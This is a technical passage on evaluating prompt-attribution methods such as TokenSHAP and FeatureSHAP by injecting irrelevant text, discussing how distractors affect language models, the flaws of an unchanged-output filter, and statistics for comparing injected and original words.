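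The researchers varied the topic of the added sentence, the names in it and the size of its numbers, which produced 58,052 problems. They checked by hand that the added sentences did not affect the correct solution. With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95 of the 100 original problems. But at most 18% of the problems that a standard prompt could solve were still solved under every kind of irrelevant sentence. The overlap in wording between the sentence and the problem made a notable difference, but the size of the numbers did not.

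The 18% figure makes the models look more fragile than they were on a typical problem, because a problem counts as failed if the model fails any one of its many variants. If a problem had 40 variants and the model had an independent 4% chance of failing each one, it would pass all of them only about 20% of the time. The result still shows that a sentence isn't necessarily safe to delete just because it seems irrelevant to a reader.

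*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added clauses that seemed relevant but did not affect the solution. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across models that included GPT-4o and o1-preview. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generated problems from diagrams of their solution steps to control where each distraction entered. The distractions affected both the models' choice of steps and the arithmetic within the steps.

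These distractions are more tempting than "lantern", because a clause about an age or a price looks relevant to a solver, so we can infer little from them about how often a random word would have the same effect.

### Random text and newer models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) came closer to random insertion. They tested seven models on eleven datasets covering question answering, reasoning, tool use and alignment, adding a randomly chosen document to each problem. They first removed the 2.7% of examples in which the added text might have helped. The random document lowered every model's average score, by between 7.6% and 64.2%.

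The upper figure, 64.2%, is high largely because it is based on harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down. The model with that drop, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 10.2 to 1.7 on one tool-use dataset. With ordinary averages over the eleven datasets, its drop would be about 25%. Some stronger models also had large drops on individual datasets. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.4 to 72.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

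Average scores can also hide changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put text made of random strings, each three to eight letters long, in front of questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5. For each question, they sampled 20 replies without the added text and 20 with it, spread over ten texts of about 10,000 tokens each. They measured how much the share of correct replies to each question changed. If the share rose by five points on half the questions and fell by five points on the other half, the average would stay the same, but their measure of instability would be 5.

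Their results on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, include these five models. All figures are in percentage points, and the last two columns subtract an estimate of what chance alone would produce.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-hit 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
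| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's raw instability was 4.6, but Zhang and colleagues estimated that two sets of replies to the same question would have given 2.2. A tester who compared a few replies with and without an injected word, and didn't subtract this baseline, would blame the word for changes that happen anyway.

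Random text can improve a model's performance as well as harm it. On GPQA, the meaningless strings raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that repeating meaningless tokens a carefully chosen number of times can improve performance. An attribution method that gave such text a positive score would be measuring a real influence.

Random text barely changed performance on most questions. The 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Which questions changed most depended on the model, and the correlation between different models' changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00. So a tester can't take a list of prompts that tolerate random text on one model and reuse it on another.

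An injection test usually adds far fewer than 10,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found smaller but still noticeable effects with strings of only 10 tokens. They put these strings in a separate message before the question, and a word in the middle of a sentence may be more disruptive. Their measure counts only whether an answer is right, so it misses changes in wording. It also averages over the ten strings, so opposite effects on the same question cancel out. Both choices would make the added text look more harmless than it would in a TokenSHAP analysis.

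Letting the models reason before answering reduced the problem. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3. But irrelevant text can also change the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed long passages of Shakespeare before difficult problems and counted the tokens that models such as Qwen3.5-27B used for reasoning. According to Zhang and colleagues, the irrelevant passages could shorten the reasoning and lower accuracy.

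Meaningless strings are not always safer to inject than real text. Zhang and colleagues compared random letters, random tokens, random web pages and earlier unrelated questions on GPT-5.4. Of the four, random letters did the most damage to the worst-hit questions on MMLU-Pro and the least on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

### Changes too small to alter the answer

Irrelevant text can affect a model in ways that don't show in its reply. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put other text in front of the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the logit of "Berlin", the correct next token, changed. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The last column is an illustration that assumes "Berlin" starts at a probability of 90% and all the other logits stay the same.

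| Text placed before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Probability of "Berlin", from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | 88% |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 75% |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 47% |

"Berlin" could remain the most probable token in all three cases. A tester who checks only the reply would then call each addition deletable, even though all three change the output distribution. The single random word, the closest of the three to an ordinary injection, had the smallest effect.

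Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, likewise found that irrelevant sentences and random tokens lowered the correct token's logit by a small but statistically significant amount, except in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both groups studied small open models, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is uncertain.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss to a small number of attention heads, the units that gather information from other positions in the text. These heads directed some of their attention to the irrelevant text and passed on less support for the right answer from the question. Blocking about ten heads in each model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four tasks.

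### Why even an empty token has an effect

Attention weights add up to one, so any new token that a position can see takes some weight from the others. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, considers the emptiest possible addition, a token whose vectors are all zeros. Its value vector is zero, so it passes on no information. But its key vector is zero too, which gives it a raw attention score of 0, and the softmax turns this into $e^0 = 1$. If $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials for the existing tokens, each existing weight $\lambda_i$ becomes

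$$\lambda_i' = \lambda_i \cdot \frac{Z}{Z+1}$$

Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 1 and 0. Then $Z = e + 1 \approx 3.72$, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding the zero vector lowers them to 0.58 and 0.21, and the remaining 0.21 goes to a token that contributes nothing. The effect shrinks as the text gets longer. With 100 tokens that all score 0, each existing weight falls by only about 1%.

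Gong tested this on small models that make predictions from tables of data. Adding one zero vector to a trained model with standard attention shifted its predictions by 0.074 on average (root mean square), and adding four shifted them by 0.218. In a modified version whose attention gives zero vectors no weight, the shifts were below 0.0002. Gong does not report whether the shifts made the predictions less accurate.

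The zero vectors also took on non-zero values as they passed through the standard model's layers, and later layers could then use information from them. An ordinary injected word starts with a non-zero vector and shifts every later word by at least one position. Testers therefore have no reason to expect any injected word to be exactly distribution-neutral in a model with standard attention.

### Which meaning the test depends on

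An injected word is sure to have a Shapley value of zero if it is a null player, meaning that adding it to any subset of the other words leaves the model's value unchanged. For a model that samples its replies, this applies to the average value. Leave-one-out only requires that deleting the word from the full prompt makes no difference, so the correct scores under the two methods can differ. For "Hilton", the correct leave-one-out score is 0 and the correct Shapley value is −0.05, so a tester who measures distance from zero would favour leave-one-out even if both calculations were perfect.

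Inserting random words secures only irrelevance, and even that is merely likely. A random draw could put "vitamin" into the prompt about staying healthy.

A tester can check whether a word is a null player if the prompt is short. The health prompt with "lantern" in it has seven words, so it takes 128 runs to cover every subset of them, or several times that if the model's replies vary. For a longer prompt, a tester could sample some of the subsets, measure how much adding the word to each one changes the reply, and accept the word if the changes are small.

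Horovicz and Goldshmidt's comparison of averages needs only a weaker assumption, that injected words influence the model less than original words do on average. This is plausible for many prompts. Placing "Calculator." before the question about Germany lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 0.2, while deleting "Germany" would remove the information that determines which capital to name. But the average also includes original words such as "for", which may well matter less than "lantern" does. Comparing the replies before and after the injection, as Vitale and colleagues did, shows whether the added text as a whole is deletable, but it doesn't check any of the smaller subsets.

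## Keeping only the cases where the output does not change

A tester can run the model with and without the injected text and discard every case in which the output differs. Vitale and colleagues used this rule, the unchanged-output filter, in their test of FeatureSHAP, which adapts TokenSHAP to programming tasks. Their December 2025 preprint compares FeatureSHAP with random scores and a language model's ratings. The 2026 journal version also compares it with TokenSHAP.

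### Scoring pieces of a prompt

FeatureSHAP scores pieces of a prompt that are usually much longer than a token. Vitale and colleagues applied it to two tasks. In one, code generation, the model writes a function from a description. GPT-4.1-mini first splits the description into pieces, copying the text exactly, and an automatic check confirms that the pieces, joined together, match the original. In one of the examples given to GPT-4.1-mini as a guide, the description of a function that searches JSON files is split into nine pieces. Some are full requirements, but one is only the words "Note that:".

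In code summarization, the model describes a Python function in ordinary language. A parser splits the function into separate pieces, one for the line that declares it and one for each top-level statement, so a whole loop counts as a single piece.

The rest of the procedure follows TokenSHAP, but it uses pieces instead of tokens and measures similarity differently. For code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording with similarity in syntax and data flow. For summaries, it uses BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, so a paraphrase can still score high. The final scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

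### The revised test

The test used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model specialised in code, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 32B). The descriptions came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and the functions came from a cleaned set of 846 CodeSearchNet functions. All the models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.

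For each prompt, Vitale and colleagues injected one extra piece at a random position. They did this in two ways:

- **A nonsensical sentence.** They had GPT write 20 grammatical but incoherent sentences and checked by hand that none contained an instruction. One begins "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes".
- **A piece of another prompt.** They took a random piece from a different item in the same benchmark, such as "implement binary search" for a prompt about manipulating strings. This is more realistic, because the injected piece looks like a genuine requirement.

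In both versions, the injected piece was within about three tokens of the length of the other pieces. A case was kept only if the model's output was exactly the same with and without the injected piece. Prompts with more than 12 pieces, about 13% of BigCodeBench and 6% of CodeSearchNet, were also dropped.

For each remaining case they recorded the Noise Score, which is the score a method gives to the injected piece and should ideally be zero. Because a prompt's scores add up to 1, the Noise Score is also the injected piece's share of the total importance.

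Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared injected words with original ones, but Vitale and colleagues left the original pieces out of the measure. They argue that they can establish a lack of influence only for the injected pieces. An original piece may also deserve a low score, as "Note that:" probably does.

Leaving out the original pieces' scores loses no information about their average. If a prompt has six pieces and the injected one scores 0.011, the other five share the remaining 0.989 and must average 0.198, whatever the method. But the Noise Score doesn't measure how the method divides that 0.989 among them, which is what a developer reading the scores would want to know.

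### Results

The random scorer gives each piece a random number between 0 and 1, then divides each number by the sum of them all. TokenSHAP scores individual tokens, so Vitale and colleagues added up the scores of the tokens in the injected piece. The table gives the mean Noise Scores, where lower is better.

| Task and model | FeatureSHAP, nonsense | TokenSHAP, nonsense | Random, nonsense | FeatureSHAP, other prompt | TokenSHAP, other prompt | Random, other prompt |
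|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.167 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.163 |
| Code summarization | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.163 |
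| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.180 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.194 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.166 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.181 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP had a lower mean than TokenSHAP and the random scorer in all 16 comparisons. TokenSHAP's mean was 1.4 to 7.4 times as high as FeatureSHAP's, and the random scorer's was 3.5 to 17 times as high. Vitale and colleagues report that both differences were statistically significant in every comparison. FeatureSHAP's median was always 0.000, so at least half of the injected pieces in each comparison scored zero or very close to it. TokenSHAP's median was 0.000 in six of the 16.

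We can also estimate the number of pieces per prompt from the random scorer's mean. In a prompt of $n$ pieces, each piece gets an average random score of $1/n$, so a mean of 0.168 corresponds to about six pieces, including the injected one. The full range of means corresponds to between five and seven pieces.

### How many cases survived

After the length limit, about 990 BigCodeBench prompts and 795 CodeSearchNet functions remained. The next table shows how many of them passed the unchanged-output filter, with approximate percentages of those totals.

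| Task and model | Nonsensical sentence | Piece of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 245 (25%) | 114 (11%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 395 (40%) | 210 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 341 (34%) | 145 (15%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 127 (13%) | 54 (5%) |
| Code summarization | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 159 (20%) | 119 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 284 (36%) | 186 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 203 (26%) | 143 (18%) |
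| GPT-4.1-nano | 217 (27%) | 148 (19%) |

Injecting even a sentence about zebras and sonar changed the output in at least 60% of cases, and injecting a piece of another prompt changed it in at least 77%. Without the filter, most test cases would have penalised methods for giving a positive score to text that did affect the output.

These percentages overstate how often the injected text mattered to a user, because exact matching counts any difference as a change. A case is dropped if the model renames a variable from "result" to "output", even though the program does the same thing. A case is also dropped if the model rephrases a comment or swaps one word of a summary for a synonym.

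Vitale and colleagues consider exact matching too strict for calculating scores, since it would treat two correct programs as completely different. They use it in the filter because they want the output to stay the same, both in what the code does and in how it is written. This strictness is reasonable because wrongly rejecting a harmless case loses the tester one data point, while wrongly accepting a harmful one makes a faithful method score worse than it should.

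Exact matching is lenient in another respect. The pieces that pass are deletable under greedy decoding, but they need not be distribution-neutral.

### Why the survivors may be unusual

The filter is more likely to keep a case if the output is short. If the injected piece had an independent 0.5% chance of changing each output token, a 100-token output would stay the same 61% of the time and a 300-token output only 22% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, and length can't be the only factor, since the filter kept similar shares of cases from both tasks although a summary is usually shorter than a program. Within each task, though, the filter probably keeps a larger share of the cases with short outputs.

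Keeping only these cases probably also favours outputs the model is confident about. If the most probable token leads by a wide margin at every step, a stray sentence is unlikely to change any of them. The injected piece is then likely to have little effect even after some of the original pieces are removed, which makes a low score easier to achieve. The test therefore provides little evidence about how FeatureSHAP handles prompts on which the model is less certain.

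Random variation in a model's outputs may remove further cases. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding only partly prevents models from giving different outputs to the same prompt. Models that run on a provider's servers can vary slightly in their outputs even under greedy decoding, and GPT-4.1-nano, the only such model in the test, had the fewest code-generation cases left. A tester could find out how many cases variation removes by running each unaltered prompt twice and counting how often the outputs differ, but the study doesn't report such a check.

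The set of prompts kept also differs by model. On code generation with nonsensical sentences, FeatureSHAP's mean was 0.010 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 0.029 for GPT-4.1-nano, but one average covers 341 prompts and the other 127. The difference may come from the prompts as well as the models. A fair comparison would require prompts for which no model's output changed.

### Whether the filter guarantees a low score

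Vitale and colleagues' filter may also determine FeatureSHAP's result in advance when combined with the leave-one-out form of TokenSHAP's algorithm. They do not discuss this problem.

Let $p$ be the original prompt, $z$ the injected piece and $M$ the model's output. A case survives only if

$$M(p + z) = M(p)$$

To score the pieces by leave-one-out, FeatureSHAP records $M(p + z)$ and then deletes each piece in turn. When it deletes $z$, the model receives the original prompt $p$ and, under greedy decoding, should produce $M(p)$ again. The filter keeps only cases where $M(p)$ is identical to $M(p + z)$, so the similarity is 1, the maximum. A higher similarity after deletion means a lower score, so no piece can score lower than $z$. If the method then subtracts the lowest score from all of them, the Noise Score is exactly 0, unless every piece ties.

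If a programmer replaced CodeBLEU with a function that returns 1 for identical outputs and a random number below 1 for all others, the scores of the original pieces would be largely meaningless, but every injected piece would still get zero.

In this case the test and the method make the same comparison. The same was true of the deletion checks that Ju and colleagues criticised for measuring how closely one attribution method resembles another. Any method that deletes whole pieces one at a time, including plain leave-one-out, would do as well as FeatureSHAP. Vitale and colleagues did not test leave-one-out.

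### Leave-one-out or exact Shapley values?

The argument applies in full only if FeatureSHAP ran just the leave-one-out prompts, and the paper contains evidence both for and against this.

Vitale and colleagues say they set the sampling ratio to 0, "considering only the essential feature combinations". Horovicz and Goldshmidt use "essential combinations" for prompts that lack exactly one token, so here the term would mean prompts that lack exactly one piece. The reported run counts are consistent with this. In a separate experiment on 400 prompts from each benchmark, FeatureSHAP needed an average of seven runs per prompt for code generation and five for summarization. Leave-one-out needs one run per piece, so these averages fit prompts of five to seven pieces. Running every non-empty subset of six pieces would take 63 runs.

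Vitale and colleagues attribute the limit of 12 pieces to the fact that exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset. Twelve pieces have 4,096 subsets, so a limit would make sense for exact Shapley values. Leave-one-out would need only 13 runs for a prompt of 13 pieces, so there would be no reason to drop that prompt.

The results don't settle the matter either. With perfectly repeatable outputs and the lowest score subtracted, leave-one-out should have given mean Noise Scores of 0.000, but they ranged from 0.009 to 0.049. The outputs may have varied between runs, or deleting the injected piece may have left a space or line break that was not in the original prompt.

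Ties could also raise the mean. If the output stays the same whichever piece is missing, all the scores are zero after subtraction, so they can't be divided by their sum. A program might then give each piece an equal share, which is about 0.17 for six pieces. Such ties would have to occur in about 7% of cases to produce FeatureSHAP's mean of 0.011 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The highest mean, 0.049, would require ties in about 28% of cases, which seems too many for ties to be the whole explanation.

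If FeatureSHAP calculated exact Shapley values, the filter would guarantee much less. The filter checks only the effect of adding the injected piece to all the original pieces. In a prompt of $n$ pieces, that comparison has a Shapley weight of $1/n$, or one sixth if there are six pieces. The other five sixths of the weight falls on comparisons the filter doesn't check, such as adding the zebra sentence to a prompt without its main request. If FeatureSHAP instead averaged over all subsets as TokenSHAP does, which approximates the Banzhaf value, the comparison the filter checks would have a weight of only about 1/32. Low scores would then be real evidence, though still from prompts selected for their stability.

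One pattern in the results fits the leave-one-out reading slightly better. Vitale and colleagues designed the pieces of other prompts to be a harder test than the nonsensical sentences. When they switched from the sentences to the pieces, TokenSHAP's mean rose in seven of the eight comparisons, while FeatureSHAP's fell in five, stayed the same in one and rose in two. We would expect this if the filter largely determines FeatureSHAP's score, however distracting the injected text is. But the evidence is weak, because the filter also kept fewer and perhaps easier cases with the pieces of other prompts.

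The explicit sampling ratio and the number of runs make leave-one-out more likely, but the non-zero means remain unexplained. Counting the model runs in the injection test itself would settle the question. Other researchers can do this because Vitale and colleagues have made their code and data public.

### Why adding up token scores handicaps TokenSHAP

The filter gives TokenSHAP no such guarantee, because TokenSHAP deletes tokens instead of whole pieces. Deleting one word of the injected sentence might leave "Zebras navigate caves using sonar echoes", and the filter hasn't checked whether the model's output stays the same with that shorter sentence in the prompt. Deleting a token that is only part of a word could leave even stranger text.

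Each such deletion may change the output only slightly, but the changes add up. In the cost experiment, TokenSHAP needed about 142 runs per code-generation prompt, which suggests prompts of about 142 tokens and pieces of about 20. Suppose a prompt has 120 original tokens and 20 injected ones. Deleting an original token lowers the similarity by 0.03 on average, and deleting an injected token lowers it by 0.01. Suppose also that at least one deletion has no effect, so that each token's final score is its share of the total drop. The Noise Score is then

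$$\frac{20 \times 0.01}{120 \times 0.03 + 20 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.2}{3.8} \approx 0.053$$

This is close to several of TokenSHAP's results, although the average injected token scores only 0.0026. Positive and negative errors can't cancel out, because subtracting the lowest score leaves no score below zero. FeatureSHAP deletes all 20 injected tokens together, which restores the original prompt and gives a score of zero.

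TokenSHAP still did much better than chance. If every token in a prompt had the same score, an injected piece with a sixth of the tokens would score about 0.167, close to the random scorer's result. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation with nonsensical sentences, TokenSHAP's mean was 0.044, about a quarter of the random scorer's. At worst, its mean was about two thirds of the random scorer's, for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with pieces of other prompts.

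Even exact Shapley values for tokens need not add up to the Shapley value of the piece they form. Suppose a model recognises the restaurant only when a prompt contains all three of the words "Krusty", "Krab" and "restaurant". Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/3, so "Krusty" and "Krab" add up to 2/3. If the tester treats "Krusty Krab" as one piece, that piece and "restaurant" are the only two players, and each gets 1/2. Vitale and colleagues make a related point when they describe FeatureSHAP as a different attribution problem and not just a sum of token scores. By the same reasoning, a sum of TokenSHAP's token scores does not estimate the same quantity as a FeatureSHAP score.

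The size of the injected text therefore affects which method the test favours. If the tester injected a single token and applied the same filter, TokenSHAP's leave-one-out run for that token would restore the original prompt, so TokenSHAP would also be guaranteed to give the injected text the lowest score. The paper's comparison cannot separate the benefit of scoring longer pieces from that of deleting exactly the injected text, which the filter has already shown not to change the output.

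### Necessary but not sufficient

Vitale and colleagues call low scores for injected text a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for correct scores, and they also asked 37 people to judge FeatureSHAP's explanations. The participants, mostly PhD and master's students from the authors' academic network, each saw six examples with the highest-scoring pieces highlighted. They rated how much they agreed that these pieces mattered most to the model's output, and the median rating for each task was 4 out of 5.

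The survey labels this question "faithfulness", but participants saw only the prompt, the output and the highlighting. They could judge whether the scores looked sensible, which is plausibility, but not whether they matched the model's computation. The paper acknowledges that the survey relies on perception and that the scores may not reflect the model's internal decision-making.

If the aim is to calculate exact Shapley values, the score need not be low either, because a piece can pass the filter and still have a nonzero Shapley value, like "Hilton" in the Paris example.

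## Statistics for comparing injected and original words

Horovicz and Goldshmidt summarised the injection test as the difference between the average score of the original words and that of the injected words. If a tester pools words from different prompts, these averages can differ even when the scores contain no information. When the scores in a prompt add up to 1, the average score in a prompt of $n$ words is $1/n$, whatever method produced them, so words from short prompts score higher on average than words from long ones.

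### Gaps that come from prompt length

Take two prompts, one with 4 original words and one with 18, and inject two words into each. The prompts now have 6 and 20 words, so a random scorer gives an average of 0.167 per word in the short prompt and 0.050 in the long one. The pooled means are

$$\text{injected: } \frac{2(0.167) + 2(0.050)}{4} = 0.108 \qquad \text{original: } \frac{4(0.167) + 18(0.050)}{22} = 0.071$$

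Half of the injected words come from the short prompt, where all the scores are high, but only 4 of the 22 original words do. As a result, the mean score is 0.037 higher for injected words than for original words, even though the scorer does not distinguish between them. This gap is larger than the 0.033 by which original words outscored injected words in TokenSHAP (2024). Adding more prompts of the same two lengths would not remove the gap, because the pooled means would converge to these values. The gap disappears if the tester injects words in proportion to the length of each prompt.

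Counting the same prompt twice has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester scores a six-word prompt, injects three words and scores it again. A random scorer gives each original word 0.167 on average before the injection and 0.111 after. If the tester pools both sets of scores, the original words average 0.139, while the injected words, which appear only in the longer version, average 0.111.

This may partly explain the gap of 0.017 for the random scorer in the 2024 table. Horovicz and Goldshmidt write that they applied each method to "both regular and injected prompts", so their average for original words may include scores from prompts without injections. However, the table's standard deviations are evidence against this explanation. Random scores vary more in shorter prompts, so double counting in the six-word example would make the standard deviation about 0.02 larger for original words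 than for injected words. In the table, it is 0.017 larger for injected words.

Sampling noise could also explain the random scorer's gap of 0.017. With 20 prompts, each containing nine original words and one injected word, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.014, so a value of 0.017 would not be unusual. With 500 such prompts, the standard error would be about 0.003, and noise alone would almost never produce a gap this large. Without the number of prompts, readers can't choose between these explanations.

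*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) compares the importance of content words, such as nouns and verbs, with that of function words, such as "for". To avoid double counting, it leaves out a scrambled version of one story, which contains exactly the same words as the original.

### The prompt as the unit of analysis

Scores from one prompt are not independent observations. If the scores sum to 1 and one word gets 0.6, the other words' scores must sum to 0.4. When a random scorer divides a total of 1 among $n$ words, any two of the scores have a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.09 in a prompt of twelve words.

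Reusing prompts usually causes a bigger problem. Some prompts tolerate almost any injected word, while others have replies that change at the slightest disturbance. Suppose a tester takes 10 prompts and tries 50 different injected words in each, which gives 500 scores. If scores from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information about the average as

$$\frac{500}{1 + 49 \times 0.3} \approx 32$$

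independent scores. A test that treats them as 500 observations would make the standard error about four times too small.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) raises a similar question. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many steps, and one analysis in the paper compares attribution with text quality at 32 steps for each of 1,000 stories. The pooled correlation is 0.197. Its standard error would be about 0.005 if all 32,000 pairs were independent, but closer to 0.03 if the steps within a story were nearly identical. The correlation is well above zero either way. The paper also reports a separate correlation for each step, using each story only once, and these range from 0.192 to 0.241.

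*XU-RS* (2026) avoids the problem by reducing each prompt to a single number. Its method scores tokens by how much they influence a model's uncertainty about its answer to a medical question. To check the scores, Achara, Sultana and colleagues blanked out the top-scored token in each of 100 questions, measured how much the uncertainty changed, and subtracted the average change from blanking out 20 random tokens in the same question.

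They then estimated the margin of error with a bootstrap. They drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the average varied. For the model SmolLM3-3B, the average advantage was 0.038, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.053. Each draw kept all the results from a question together, so the interval reflects the number of questions, not the number of tokens.

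### Putting prompts on the same scale

To remove the effect of length, a tester can multiply each score by the number of words in its prompt. A word with an average share of the importance then scores 1, and a random scorer averages 1 for both injected and original words. A perfect method gives injected words 0 at any length. The best possible difference between the two groups, however, depends on how many words the tester added. It is 1.5 for the prompt with 4 original words and 1.11 for the prompt with 18.

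Alternatively, the tester can rank the words within each prompt, giving tied words the average of the ranks they occupy. Ranks do not depend on how a method scales its scores, so the uncertainty about TokenSHAP's normalisation would not matter.

However, ranks discard the size of the scores. Achara and colleagues recalculated the scores for four artificial examples with different numbers of samples. In one version, the token rankings were almost identical, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the scores differed by about 16%, exceeding the researchers' 10% limit. Rankings that stable would support a claim that injected words score lower than original ones, but a claim that injected words score close to zero also requires accurate values.

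Running the analysis on both scales shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. The study of diffusion models similarly repeated one analysis without its usual normalisation. The main pattern remained, although a peak near the end became less sharp.

### Shuffling the labels within a prompt

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would give the injected words such low scores. Consider a prompt of 12 words, two of them injected. If the scores have nothing to do with which words the tester injected, any two of the 12 were equally likely to carry the label "injected". There are

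$$\binom{12}{2} = 66$$

ways to assign the two labels. The p-value is the share of these arrangements in which the two labelled words score at least as low, in total, as the words the tester really injected. Even if the injected words have the two lowest scores, the p-value is 1/66, or about 0.015, because the real arrangement is itself one of the 66.

One prompt therefore can't provide very strong evidence. If the tester adds up the ranks of two injected words, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when one word ranks lowest and the other ranks second or third lowest. With one injected word among 12, the p-value can't fall below 1/12.

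The evidence accumulates over many prompts. The tester calculates the gap within each prompt and averages the gaps, then shuffles the labels inside every prompt and averages again. Labels never move from one prompt to another, so differences in length can't create a gap. Ten prompts with 66 arrangements each have more than $10^{18}$ combined arrangements, so the tester uses a random sample of them. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

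$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

The simpler formula $b/B$ can give a p-value of zero, which is impossible if one counts all the arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages make this mistake, and that published p-values from such tests are usually too small by about $1/B$. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), $(b+1)/(B+1)$ is exact if the shuffled arrangements all differ from each other and from the real one. If the shuffles can repeat, its p-values are slightly too large.

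*Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) recounts that researchers in language processing have long used randomised tests, particularly to compare translation systems. These tests suit importance scores because they require no assumption about how the scores are distributed. However, the labels "injected" and "original" must be interchangeable if the method cannot tell the two kinds of word apart. This condition fails if the tester always injects words at the end of a prompt, since a method that gives low scores to whatever comes last will pass without detecting anything about the words themselves. Inserting words at random, with every position equally likely, removes this problem.

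Word type can matter too. If function words usually score low, comparing an injected "lantern" with every original word, including "for", puts the method at a disadvantage. The tester could compare injected nouns only with original nouns and shuffle the labels only among nouns. In one of its tests, *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) likewise shuffles labels only among words of similar length.

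### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs only one number per prompt, such as the gap between the mean scores of original and injected words, multiplied by $n$. It ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the ranks of the positive gaps with those of the negative ones. Suppose six prompts give these results:

| Gap | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
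|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by size | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The only negative gap has rank 2. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, all $2^6 = 64$ patterns of signs would be equally likely. In three of them, the ranks of the negative gaps add up to 2 or less: no negative gaps, only rank 1, or only rank 2. So the one-sided p-value is 3/64, or about 0.047.

The same test can compare two attribution methods on the same prompts. Vitale and colleagues used it to compare FeatureSHAP with each competing method, pairing the two methods' Noise Scores for each injected piece. *TokSuite* (2025) uses it to compare pairs of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, on the same tasks.

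The signed-rank test and the mean can favour different methods. In one of Vitale and colleagues' comparisons, on code summarization with GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP had a mean Noise Score of 0.035, where lower is better, and a language model asked to rate the pieces had 0.031. But the test favoured FeatureSHAP, whose median was 0.000 against 0.020. FeatureSHAP usually did better but made a few large errors, which affect the mean more than the ranks. A developer who worries about rare but serious mistakes would care more about the mean.

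The usual version of the test drops pairs with no difference. If two methods often give injected text a score of exactly zero, many pairs will be dropped, and the p-value will be based only on the prompts where the methods' scores differ. A report should therefore give the number of ties.

### How large the difference is

With enough prompts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a tester also needs a measure of its size. Cliff's delta compares every original word with every injected word. It is the share of pairs in which the original word scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower:

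$$\delta = P(\text{original} > \text{injected}) - P(\text{original} < \text{injected})$$

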